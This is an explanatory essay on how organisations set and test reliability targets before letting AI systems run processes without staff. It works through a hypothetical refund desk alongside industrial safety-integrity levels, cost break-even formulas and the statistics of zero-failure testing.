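# Reliability thresholds and human-baseline margins for AI systems that operate without staff

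## What does it mean for an AI system to run a process without staff?

Unattended operation means that an AI system runs a process while no person operates it or approves each result. Ordinary software has worked this way for decades in narrow jobs such as clearing card payments, where programmers wrote the rules in advance. Companies and public bodies now also hand over work that used to need a person's judgement, such as answering customers, renewing prescriptions or driving, to systems whose behaviour nobody wrote out rule by rule. Because these systems sometimes fail, someone has to set a reliability threshold, the number of failures that is tolerable, before the staff leave. The staff also made mistakes, so the threshold is often set relative to their record, with a margin for how far the system may fall short of it.

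Engineers have long graded the division of work between people and machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house AI agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. An AI agent is a system that takes actions through software tools, such as issuing a refund, as well as producing text. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for agents, named after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver gives the go-ahead only in specified risky situations, while an observer can do little more than watch.

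Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a capacity to operate without outside guidance. Feng and colleagues treat it as a design decision. In their view, a very capable agent has little autonomy if its developers make it ask before every step, while a weak agent can have a lot if it runs all day on simple tasks. This second view suits a discussion of thresholds better, because an organisation chooses to withdraw staff and can be asked to justify that choice.

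### Operator, reviewer, manager

"Without staff" can mean that nobody is at the controls, that nobody reviews each result, or that nobody manages the work. A driverless taxi has nobody at the controls. In Utah's prescription pilot, physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, after which the AI is meant to renew routine prescriptions without a doctor reviewing each one (Axios, *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). A San Francisco shop has no human manager. An AI agent hired its workers (Fortune, 2026) and later dismissed one (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026).

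A process can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. The shop had human workers but no human boss, whereas the taxi has no driver but is run by a company. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) further separates the authority to perform a task from the authority to break it into parts, to start it, and to change how people and AI work together. Software that settles refunds may have the authority to perform that task but not to change the refund policy. A process is unattended if no person operates it or reviews each result. It normally still has a manager, if only because someone must set the threshold and answer for it.

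Other people stay involved too, but none of them has to approve an ordinary result before it takes effect. Remote staff help a driverless car that has stopped at a blocked road. When the system cannot settle a case, it escalates the case to a person. In Utah, for example, Axios found that a patient whose prescription the chatbot won't renew can get a code for a free video consultation with a doctor. Auditors read a sample of finished cases, perhaps weeks later, and engineers repair the system after it fails.

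In early 2026, people were usually still involved in the work of agents built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on nearly a million tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are rough because Anthropic's own model classified the calls and the company could not see what its customers' staff did downstream. In Anthropic's coding product, experienced users had largely moved from approving the agent's actions to watching it work. They let it run without any approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

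### An invented refund desk

A hypothetical refund desk at an online retailer decides 10,000 cases a month, and its staff get 2% of them, or 200, wrong. Most of these errors are refunds of the wrong amount or refusals that the policy did not justify. In about two of the 200, or 1 in 5,000 of all cases, the staff send money or personal data to the wrong person. These worse errors form their own severity class, a group of failures with similar harm that gets its own limit. The retailer wants an AI system to take over the desk day and night, with nobody approving its decisions.

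While a clerk still approves each decision, the system's error rate differs from the one customers experience. If the software gets 4% of its draft decisions wrong and the clerk catches half of the errors, customers see a 2% error rate. Without the clerk they see 4%, although the software is the same. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe a human in the clerk's role as a backstop. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable when it runs on its own.

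How much protection the retailer loses by removing the clerk depends on how many bad drafts the clerk catches. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports automated checks by citing a company study in which only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) stopped a dangerous command planted in a coding session. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Refund clerks are not software testers, and they may do much better. But if the clerk catches only a tenth of the bad drafts, customers already see an error rate of 3.6%, and the review provides little protection. The retailer ought to measure the catch rate before it estimates the effect of removing the clerk.

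Staff also notice things that nobody told them to look for. When forty customers claim refunds on the same kettle in one morning, or a run of claims comes from accounts opened the day before, a clerk mentions it to a supervisor. An unattended system will process those claims under its existing categories unless its designers gave it a way to stop. This is why Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person. The retailer has to count escalations as well as errors, because a system that escalated every case would never fail by this standard but would do no work.

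Removing staff can also keep some failures out of the records. Colleagues often discover a clerk's mistake when they reopen the file. Without them, the retailer learns of mistakes mainly through complaints, which will reveal wrongly refused refunds but probably not wrongly paid ones. If recorded errors fall after the staff leave, part of the drop may be because fewer errors are detected.

### Failures per what?

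The best denominator for a failure rate depends on the type of work. Failure per case divides wrong decisions by all decisions, which suits a desk that decides individual cases. Failure per hour divides failures by hours of operation, which suits continuous activities such as flying. Failure per demand divides failures by the number of times a protective function had to act, which suits functions that are idle most of the time, such as an emergency brake.

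The choice changes the figure a great deal. The refund staff make their 200 errors in about 160 working hours a month, or 1.25 an hour. A system that runs around the clock makes the same 200 errors in 720 hours, or 0.28 an hour. The hourly rate is more than three quarters lower, but customers still face the same number of errors each month.

Suppose the system also has a check that should block any payment to a bank account unconnected with the purchase. If 50 of the month's 10,000 cases call for the check and it misses one, that lost payment represents a failure rate of 2% per demand and 1 in 10,000 per case. Suppliers may also quote reliability per tool call. If a refund takes ten calls, each call fails independently 1 time in 500, and any failure spoils the case, a supplier could truthfully advertise 99.8% reliability even though about 2% of cases (1 − 0.998¹⁰) would be spoiled.

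Even with its unit attached, an error rate holds only for an operating domain, meaning the kinds of cases and conditions for which someone has tested and approved the system. Suppose the software gets 1% of simple claims and 11% of disputed claims wrong. In a month with 9,000 simple and 1,000 disputed claims, it makes 90 + 110 = 200 errors, which matches the staff's 2% error rate. If the mix shifts to 7,000 simple and 3,000 disputed claims, it makes 70 + 330 = 400 errors, so its error rate doubles to 4% even though the software hasn't changed.

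Pan and colleagues write that any reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a specified set of operating conditions, and documented evidence. They add that operators of AI systems rarely record exposure (the miles, task-hours or tool calls over which failures occurred), and without it, a failure count cannot be turned into a failure rate. In their data on four driverless-car developers, raw counts of disengagements ranked the companies differently from counts adjusted for mileage. If the retailer changes the model, the instructions or a connected tool, it must retest whatever the change affects, because the earlier evidence no longer covers it.

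Classical reliability engineering uses the same elements when it defines reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a stated time in stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that this definition transfers to AI agents yet, because an agent may meet any web page or request and people disagree about what counts as failure. That seems right for a general-purpose assistant, but a refund desk is an easier case. It has a written policy, a known stream of claims and a short list of harms, so the retailer can define failure and the domain with some effort. If the retailer can't define them for a process, that process is a poor candidate for unattended operation.

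### Being able to do it, and doing it every time

A system has the capability to do a task if it can do it at all, while its reliability depends on whether it does the task every time it comes up and what happens when it doesn't. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control, and used their findings to divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

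An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way each time it gets the same task under identical conditions. The paper's example of inconsistency is a refund agent that approves an identical request on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two. The paper scores consistency of outcome by running each task several times, taking the share of successes *p*, computing (2*p* − 1)², and averaging the result over all tasks. Suppose two agents both succeed 60% of the time. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the others, so *p* is 1 or 0 for every task and it scores 1. The other succeeds 60% of the time on every task and scores 0.04. A benchmark that reports average accuracy would give both agents the same result, but a retailer could find the 40% of tasks that the first agent fails and route them to a person. The score measures only consistency, so an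 agent that is wrong every time also gets a 1.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions shift. For example, a payment service may time out, a database may return its fields in a different order, or two customers may word the same request differently, one writing "cancel my subscription" and the other "end my plan". A robust agent treats those two requests alike.

Predictability is how well the system's stated confidence indicates whether it will succeed. It has two parts. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a system is perfectly calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is whether confidence is higher on the cases the system gets right than on those it gets wrong. Discrimination probably matters more for an unattended desk, because escalation depends on it. A system that reports 98% confidence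 on every claim, and is right on 98% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the retailer decide which claims to send to a person.

Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly, as how often an agent breaks a set constraint and how bad the consequences are. An agent that skips an identity check has violated a constraint even if the caller was the account holder, because the next caller may not be. They measure risk by multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity, and they leave it out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. The refund desk counts misdirected money and data separately for the same reason, since two such cases a month would be hard to notice in a total of 200.

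A system that is sometimes wrong needs a measure of reliability as well as accuracy, because two systems with equal accuracy can fail in quite different ways. Rabanser and colleagues grant that a system that is never wrong would not need the second measure. When they tested 15 models, reliability improved more slowly than accuracy did.

### The parts of a threshold

To set a rule for the refund desk, the retailer first needs a reliability target, which is the highest failure rate, per case or per hour, at which the system may operate. It might choose 2% for wrong decisions of all kinds and 1 in 5,000 for money or data sent to the wrong person. The retailer also needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of the people or human-run process it compares the system with. The staff's 2% counts as a baseline if somebody checked a proper sample of their decisions, but not if it is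 a supervisor's impression.

A non-inferiority margin is the largest shortfall against the baseline that the retailer will accept, set before the test. With a margin of half a percentage point, the retailer would accept a system that gets up to 2.5% of cases wrong. This limit would replace the flat 2% target for ordinary errors, and the retailer could still allow no margin for serious errors.

Test results can't show for certain whether the system is within that limit, because a test covers only some cases and the result depends partly on luck. The confidence bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a stated level of confidence. If the system gets 20 of 1,000 test cases wrong, the observed rate is 2%, but the 95% bound is about 2.9%, so the retailer could not yet claim to have met its limit of 2.5%.

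Pre-registration guards against widening the margin to a full point after the results are in. The retailer makes a dated record of the threshold, margin, data and method of analysis before anyone sees results. Once the system is live, the retailer replaces the test with an error budget, which is the number of failures it allows in a period. When the budget is used up, the retailer must restrict operation, such as by sending some kinds of claim back to people. At 10,000 cases a month, a limit of 2.5% gives a budget of 250 wrong decisions, and a limit of 1 in 5,000 allows two payments or files sent to the wrong person.

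## How is a reliability target chosen?

The retailer set its targets of 2% for wrong decisions and 1 in 5,000 for misdirected money or data to match its staff's record. It could instead have based them on how much harm it will tolerate, or on what a correct decision earns and a wrong one costs. These three methods can produce quite different targets for the same desk.

### Starting from tolerable harm

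To work from harm, an organisation first sets a ceiling on the losses it will accept. The failure rate, multiplied by the exposure (the number of cases or hours) and by the severity of each failure, must not exceed that ceiling. Suppose the retailer will accept losses of $10,000 a month from misdirected money and data, and each such failure costs $5,000 on average. At 10,000 cases a month, the highest acceptable rate is 10,000 / (10,000 × 5,000), or 1 in 5,000. At 20,000 cases a month, the same ceiling requires a rate of 1 in 10,000.

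Engineers use the same reasoning for protective equipment, such as a valve that opens when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Omron, a maker of automation equipment, gives the formula PFDavg = h / d in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* PFDavg is the average probability that the equipment fails when it has to act, h is the tolerable rate of accidents, and d is the rate at which the equipment has to act. If the pressure gets too high once in five years and the owners will tolerate an explosion once in 10,000 years, the valve may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it has to open (0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005).

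The number of demands on a protective system matters as much as the quality of its equipment. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, wants engineers to account for failures in ordinary control systems that make the protective system act more often. The refund desk's check on bank accounts is affected in the same way. If a new version of the AI system proposes twice as many payments to the wrong account, twice as many will get through, even though the check works as well as before.

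IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, groups targets of this kind into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, gives the limits for each level from the standard's 2010 edition. That edition has one table for functions that rarely have to act and another for functions that act often or continuously, and HSE sets the boundary between them at one demand a year. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) also gives the factor by which a function at each level reduces the risk.

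| Level | Dangerous failures per demand (rarely used functions) | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

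SIL 3 can therefore mean fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 demands or fewer than 1 in 10 million hours. The two scales differ by a factor of 10,000, which is roughly the number of hours in a year (8,760). A function that has to act once a year and fails 1 time in 1,000 will fail about once in 8.8 million hours. Official summaries differ on the limits. HSE gives 1 failure in a million demands as the best anyone may claim at SIL 4, whereas the limit in the 2010 table is 1 in 100,000. HSE wrote its guidance while parts of the standard were still drafts, so the later table is the safer guide.

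The refund desk falls outside these tables. If they covered it, the hourly limits would apply, because its bank-account check acts about 50 times a month. One lost payment every four months is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ failures an hour, which is 35 times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows. That rate isn't alarming, because a lost refund doesn't injure anyone. The retailer also couldn't earn a SIL by measuring failures alone. HSE explains that each level also has requirements for design and software methods, and these are stricter for programmable parts that can behave in ill-defined ways.

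According to HSE, when a safety function depends on a human operator, engineers typically assume that the operator will fail to act correctly on 1 demand in 10, or 1 in 100 if the alarms, instructions and training are exceptionally good. Removing the person therefore changes the target. If a clerk used to catch nine in ten bad payments, the software must produce a tenth as many bad payments as before to protect customers equally well without the clerk.

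At the strict end of the scale, HSE does not let a supplier claim that a protective system has a rate of dangerous failure below 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in a billion hours. Civil aviation uses the same number to limit the danger a designer may leave in an aircraft. The designer has to show that any catastrophic failure condition is likely to arise less than about once in a billion flight hours. This limit applies to each failure condition separately, so it does not limit the overall rate of crashes.

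The European Commission suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for driverless vehicles, in a footnote to the 2022 text of Regulation 2022/1426, its rules for approving automated driving systems. This limit counts deaths, so it can't be compared directly with a limit on failures. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day would operate for about 11 million hours a year and, at the suggested rate, kill about one person in that time.

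The figure is only indicative, and the manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the technology. It may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, lists injury rate, collision rate and energy of impact as possible measures. It also notes that the 10⁻⁷ example leaves out the performance of careful drivers, which manufacturers should consider under the regulation where data exist. The European Commission (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026, so a manufacturer applying now must use the amended text.

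### Starting from the process replaced

The Commission took its figure from accidents involving today's buses, coaches, trucks and cars, so in effect it asks that a new vehicle be no worse than the traffic already on the road. A French rule makes this comparison explicit by requiring a new system to be *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), or "overall at least as good", as the system it replaces. Simon Burton, an engineer at Bosch, discusses the rule in the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020).

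GAMAB is attractive because nobody has to agree on how much harm is tolerable in the abstract. The refund desk's customers already face a 2% error rate, and a system that matches it leaves them no worse off overall. But the rule also carries over the faults of the old process, so if careless staff had got 6% of cases wrong, the AI system would be allowed to do the same. GAMAB also requires an earlier system for comparison, and Burton notes that automated driving might count as a fundamentally new technology, which would have none. The refund desk does have one, since the software would do the same job as the staff under the same policy.

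British regulators often ask for more than matching past performance. Under the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), an organisation must keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more would be disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose the AI system misdirects one payment a month, half the staff's rate, and a further check would halve that again, saving $2,500 a month on average. ALARP requires the retailer to add the check if it costs $500 a month, even though the system already satisfies GAMAB, but the retailer can reasonably decline if it costs $50,000 a month.

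ALARP therefore gives the retailer a rule for when to stop improving the system, and the failure rate at that point will fall as better checks become cheaper. Burton applies this to driving. If good engineering practice could make an automated car much safer than the average driver, comparing the car with current accident statistics may not be enough to justify it. I expect people to apply the same argument to office work before long, because software checks are usually cheap to add.

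### Starting from cost

An organisation can also ask at what success rate automation would pay. Let V be the value of a case handled correctly, L the loss from a failure, c the running cost of the system per case, and H the net value per case of leaving the work to people, after their wages and mistakes. If the system succeeds with probability *p*, it earns V in a share *p* of cases, loses L in the rest, and costs c every time. It does exactly as well as the people when

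*p*V − (1 − *p*)L − c = H.

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(V + L) = H + c + L, and so

*p* = (H + c + L) / (V + L).

When V = $10, H = $4 and c = $0.50, a failure cost of $500 gives a break-even success rate of 504.5 / 510, or 98.9%. A failure cost of $5,000 raises it to 5,004.5 / 5,010, or 99.9%.

The arithmetic is easier to follow as a maximum failure rate, (V − H − c) / (V + L). The numerator, here $5.50, is what the organisation gains each time the system succeeds at a case a person would otherwise have handled. The denominator is the full cost of a failure, including the $10 that a correct decision would have earned. The organisation can tolerate one failure in about 93 cases if the loss is $500, and one in about 911 if it is $5,000. If people did the work so cheaply that H exceeded $9.50, even a perfect system would earn less than they do.

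METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, said in January 2026 that some tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. METR did not show a calculation, but the figure is plausible. With the values above, the system breaks even at 98% when a failure costs $265, about 26 times what a correct case is worth. Verification reduces L. If an automatic test caught every failure before it did harm, and each failure then cost only $5 in wasted effort, the system would break even at 63%.

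The inputs also have to be consistent. If the refund staff got 2% of cases wrong and each error cost $500, their errors alone would cost $10 a case, so H could not be $4. It is more believable that the staff make many cheap errors and a few expensive ones. Suppose an ordinary error costs $20 and a misdirected payment costs $5,000. With the staff's error rates and wages of about $4.40 a case, H comes to $4.

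With two kinds of failure, the system breaks even when 30*q*₁ + 5,010*q*₂ = 5.5, where *q*₁ is the rate of ordinary errors and *q*₂ the rate of misdirected payments. If ordinary errors stay at about 2%, they cost $0.60 of the $5.50. The remaining $4.90 covers a misdirected payment in about 1 case in 1,000, or ten a month, compared with the two that staff make. By this calculation, the retailer could let misdirected payments rise fivefold and still break even, because it would save so much on wages.

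Customers might disagree, since they would bear much of the added risk and receive none of the savings on wages. The break-even rate can help the retailer decide whether automation is worth attempting, but it shouldn't override a limit on harm to other people. Where the methods give different targets, the retailer should adopt the strictest. For misdirected payments, that means keeping the limit of 1 in 5,000 and tightening it if a further check proves cheap.

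### A target for each severity class

The two-part calculation also shows why a single average target is inadequate. The staff make 200 errors a month, which meets a 2% target, and an AI system might make the same number. The staff's errors include two misdirected payments and cost 198 × $20 + 2 × $5,000 = $13,960. If the AI system's errors included 20 misdirected payments, they would cost 180 × $20 + 20 × $5,000 = $103,600.

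An average can also hide a high risk to a particular group of people. Burton describes an automated car that is more likely than a human driver to misidentify road workers and hit them. Most stretches of motorway have no road workers, so the car could still have an excellent average record. He doubts that a court or the public would accept such a car. If it saved enough lives elsewhere, it would still pass a test of positive risk balance, which requires an automated system to cause less total harm than the human activity it replaces.

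A severity class for deaths would not solve this problem, because it would count a dead road worker and a dead passenger the same. The Commission partly addresses it with a separate rule that a vehicle may not prioritise the lives of people inside it over the lives of those outside. JRC warns manufacturers against simply adding up the remaining risks, because the failures that remain after testing tend to occur in rare conditions. An organisation may therefore need separate targets for particular groups of people or kinds of case, as well as for each level of harm.

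Few writers have put numbers on severity classes for AI systems in offices. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, proposes limits for four classes of use, expressed as failures per 1,000 requests:

- 1 for critical decisions, such as credit and medical triage
- 5 for customer-facing work, such as service chatbots and help with claims
- 20 for internal tools, such as document search
- 100 for experiments

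Bajaj weights failures by severity before comparing them with these limits. A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5.

The refund desk would probably count as customer-facing, which would allow it 50 weighted failures in 10,000 cases. If its ordinary errors are low-severity and its misdirected payments are critical, the staff score 198 × 0.5 + 2 × 3 = 105, more than double the limit. An AI system that made no ordinary errors but misdirected 16 payments would score 48 and pass, even though it would lose $80,000 a month, almost six times as much as the staff. This happens because a critical failure has only six times the weight of a low-severity one but costs the refund desk 250 times as much. A separate limit on misdirected payments would have prevented this problem.

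Bajaj gives little justification for the numbers. He defends the strictest limit, 0.1%, as consistent with the Basel banking rules on model risk and with a threshold for customer harm from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, but quotes no figure from either and cites an EU regulation on digital resilience as the source for Basel. The worked example also contains a tenfold error. One critical and one high-severity failure in 100,000 credit decisions amount to 0.05 weighted failures per 1,000, or 5% of the limit, but Bajaj reports 50% and gives the system a warning.

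Bajaj recommends that legal, compliance, product and engineering staff agree on the class before anyone selects a model. This advice does hold up, because a team that has already picked its model has an obvious reason to prefer a class in which that model passes.

### Are the numbers only conventions?

A sceptic could argue that these limits are conventions presented as science. The boundaries of the safety integrity levels are powers of ten, and tolerable risk is unlikely to fall into steps of exactly that size. The Commission's 10⁻⁷ and Bajaj's limits of 1, 5, 20 and 100 are also round numbers. Even the break-even formula, which looks the most objective, depends on someone's estimate of what a failure costs.

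Burton argues that the main safety claim for an automated car should describe safe driving, such as anticipating hazards and obeying the law, with statistics as supporting evidence. He writes that the aim should not be "to provide some arbitrary statistic". People can also take false comfort in a very strict numerical target if nobody could run enough tests to check it.

The sceptic is right that a person has to choose the number, because no measurement can establish how many deaths or lost refunds are acceptable. But people make that choice even when they don't write it down. A retailer that describes its refund system only as "highly reliable" has still accepted some failure rate, and nobody outside the company can find out what it is. When the number is explicit, outsiders can work out its consequences and object to them. For example, anyone can convert 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour into deaths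 per year for a given fleet. JRC could identify what the Commission's example leaves out because the Commission had stated where the figure came from. The error in Bajaj's example is easy to find because Bajaj published the formula.

This defence works only if the reasoning is published along with the number. A reader can check Bajaj's arithmetic but not the claim that 0.1% follows from banking rules, because the steps from the rules to the number are missing. It also matters who chooses the number. When the Commission was drafting its driving rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that manufacturers would define the acceptable level of safety for their own vehicles, and said that authorities should set it. The Commission kept the provision in the 2022 text, although an approval authority must still accept the remaining risk before the vehicle enters service. I think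 ETSC had the better argument, at least where the people at risk have no say in the manufacturer's decision.

The retailer has the same conflict of interest on a smaller scale. It can reduce the problem by recording the monthly loss it will accept ($10,000), the amount it expects a misdirected payment to cost ($5,000), and who agreed to each figure. The $10,000 is still a choice, but if misdirected payments turn out to cost $20,000 each, anyone with the record can work out that the target should have been 1 in 20,000.

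## How much testing does a reliability claim need?

The retailer has set a limit of 1 misdirected payment in 5,000 cases and now needs to test whether the system meets it. Processing 5,000 old claims without misdirecting a payment wouldn't prove that it does, because a system that fails exactly 1 time in 5,000 has a 37% chance of the same result, and one that fails twice as often has a 14% chance. The test has to include enough claims that a system over the limit is unlikely to pass by luck.

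### Trials without a failure

If a system fails independently on a share *f* of cases, it handles one case correctly with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* cases in a row with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To claim a failure rate below *f* with 95% confidence, the tester chooses *n* so that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean run:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for *n* gives

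*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*).

For a failure rate of 1%, this is −2.9957 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the tester needs 299 trials without a failure. A rate of 0.1% requires 2,995 trials, and 0.01% requires 29,956. The refund desk's limit of 1 in 5,000 requires 14,978 trials, or about a month and a half of claims.

Because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f* when *f* is small, the number of trials needed is about 3/*f*. Equivalently, a tester who has seen no failures in *n* trials can claim a failure rate below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 cases without a failure, the retailer could claim a rate below 0.3%.

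If the system fails once during the test, the tester needs more cases to support the same claim. The chance of at most one failure in *n* cases is (1 − *f*)ⁿ + *nf*(1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻¹, and the tester needs the *n* at which this falls to 5%. The table gives the number of cases needed for 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
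| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 14,978 | 23,718 | 31,477 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

Allowing one failure lengthens the test by almost 60%, but it can still be sensible because a test that permits none is more likely to reject a good system. A system that misdirects only 1 payment in 50,000, ten times better than the limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 14,978 cases. If the retailer plans for 23,718 cases and permits one failure, the chance of rejecting this system drops to about 8%.

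The retailer has to make that choice before testing starts. If it plans 14,978 cases, sees one failure and only then extends the test to 23,718, a system exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass. Its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

### Driving and flying

Much more testing is needed when the failures are deaths. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same fleet could show that it does no worse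 on injuries in two months if it injured nobody.

The 275 million miles is a minimum, since even a fleet as safe as human drivers would probably kill someone over that distance. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion.

At the same speed, a larger fleet of 3,000 cars driving ten hours a day would cover 275 million miles in about a year. But those cars would already be in public use, so the evidence would come too late for the decision to release them. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't establish safety before release. They recommended simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies, along with regulation that officials revise as evidence comes in.

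Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is even harder to demonstrate by testing. By the 3/*n* rule, a tester would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that such testing is infeasible in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined reliability growth models, which predict future failures from the trend as engineers find and fix faults, and found that these models still require excessive testing.

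Some designers hope to reach such rates by having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that if one version fails, another can still work. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli identify independence as the key assumption in this design. Testers can check it directly only by observing how often the versions fail together, which again takes an impossible amount of testing at these rates.

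Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that no one can confirm that software meets ultra-high dependability requirements. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that the earlier paper grew out of demands for fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour in some safety-critical systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

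SIL 4 has two scales, and one takes much more testing than the other. For a rarely used function, the limit of 1 failure in 10,000 demands needs 29,956 trials without a failure, which an automated test rig may be able to run. For a function in continuous use, the limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour needs about 300 million hours. Most office work is closer to the first case. The refund desk, for example, can replay 14,978 archived claims far faster than customers submitted them.

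### Evidence from outside the test

The zero-failure formula leaves out what engineers know about how a system works, and that knowledge can greatly shorten the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point to the safety subsystems in driverless cars, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. These are simple enough that they may not need machine learning, so engineers can verify them by conventional methods.

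The refund desk's bank-account check could serve the same purpose. Suppose the retailer has shown that the AI system proposes a payment to an unconnected account in at most 50 of 10,000 cases. To keep misdirected payments below 1 in 5,000 cases, the check can miss at most 1 in 25 of those proposals. The formula then requires 74 trials of the check without a miss (ln 0.05 / ln 0.96 = 73.4), compared with 14,978 trials of the whole system.

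This saving depends on the trial payments resembling the bad payments the AI system will propose, and on the check failing for different reasons from the system it guards. A second AI agent might therefore be a poor check. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates gave the wrong joint failure rate.

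Another approach is to quantify how confident engineers are in a system before testing starts, so that they can estimate how likely a system that passes is to meet the limit. The zero-failure formula doesn't provide this estimate. Its 95% confidence means that a system at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing, not that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being acceptable. If a supplier submitted 100 systems that all failed slightly more often than the limit allows, about five would pass even though none were acceptable.

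Bayesian inference gives the missing probability by starting with a probability for each possible failure rate and updating these probabilities as test results arrive. However, few people can justify a starting probability for every possible rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, the method Zhao and colleagues use, requires much less. The assessor names the failure rate the designers aimed for, ε, and states a confidence θ that they achieved it. The method then uses the most pessimistic starting probabilities that fit this statement.

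For a test without failures, the pessimistic assumption is that a system that missed its goal fails at almost exactly the limit, *p*, because that is the hardest kind of unacceptable system to detect. The number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence is then approximately

*n* = ln[19(1 − θ) / θ] / (*p* − ε).

The 19 comes from 95% confidence, which corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1, so the test needs to slightly more than double those odds.

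Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem, assuming a design goal of cars 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who was 90% confident that the designers had met the goal would need 69 million miles without a death to conclude that the cars were at least as safe as people. One who was only 10% confident would need 476 million, well above the original 275 million. If the retailer were 90% confident that its refund desk met a design goal of 1 misdirected payment in 50,000, it would need to test only about 4,150 cases. At 50% confidence, it would need about 16,400, slightly more than if it had ignored its prior knowledge.

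Failures during testing remove the advantage of prior confidence. Suppose driverless cars caused 43 deaths during testing and their developer wanted to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. An assessor with 90% prior confidence would need 79 billion miles of testing, while an ordinary Bayesian analysis that began by treating all failure rates as equally likely would need 6.4 billion.

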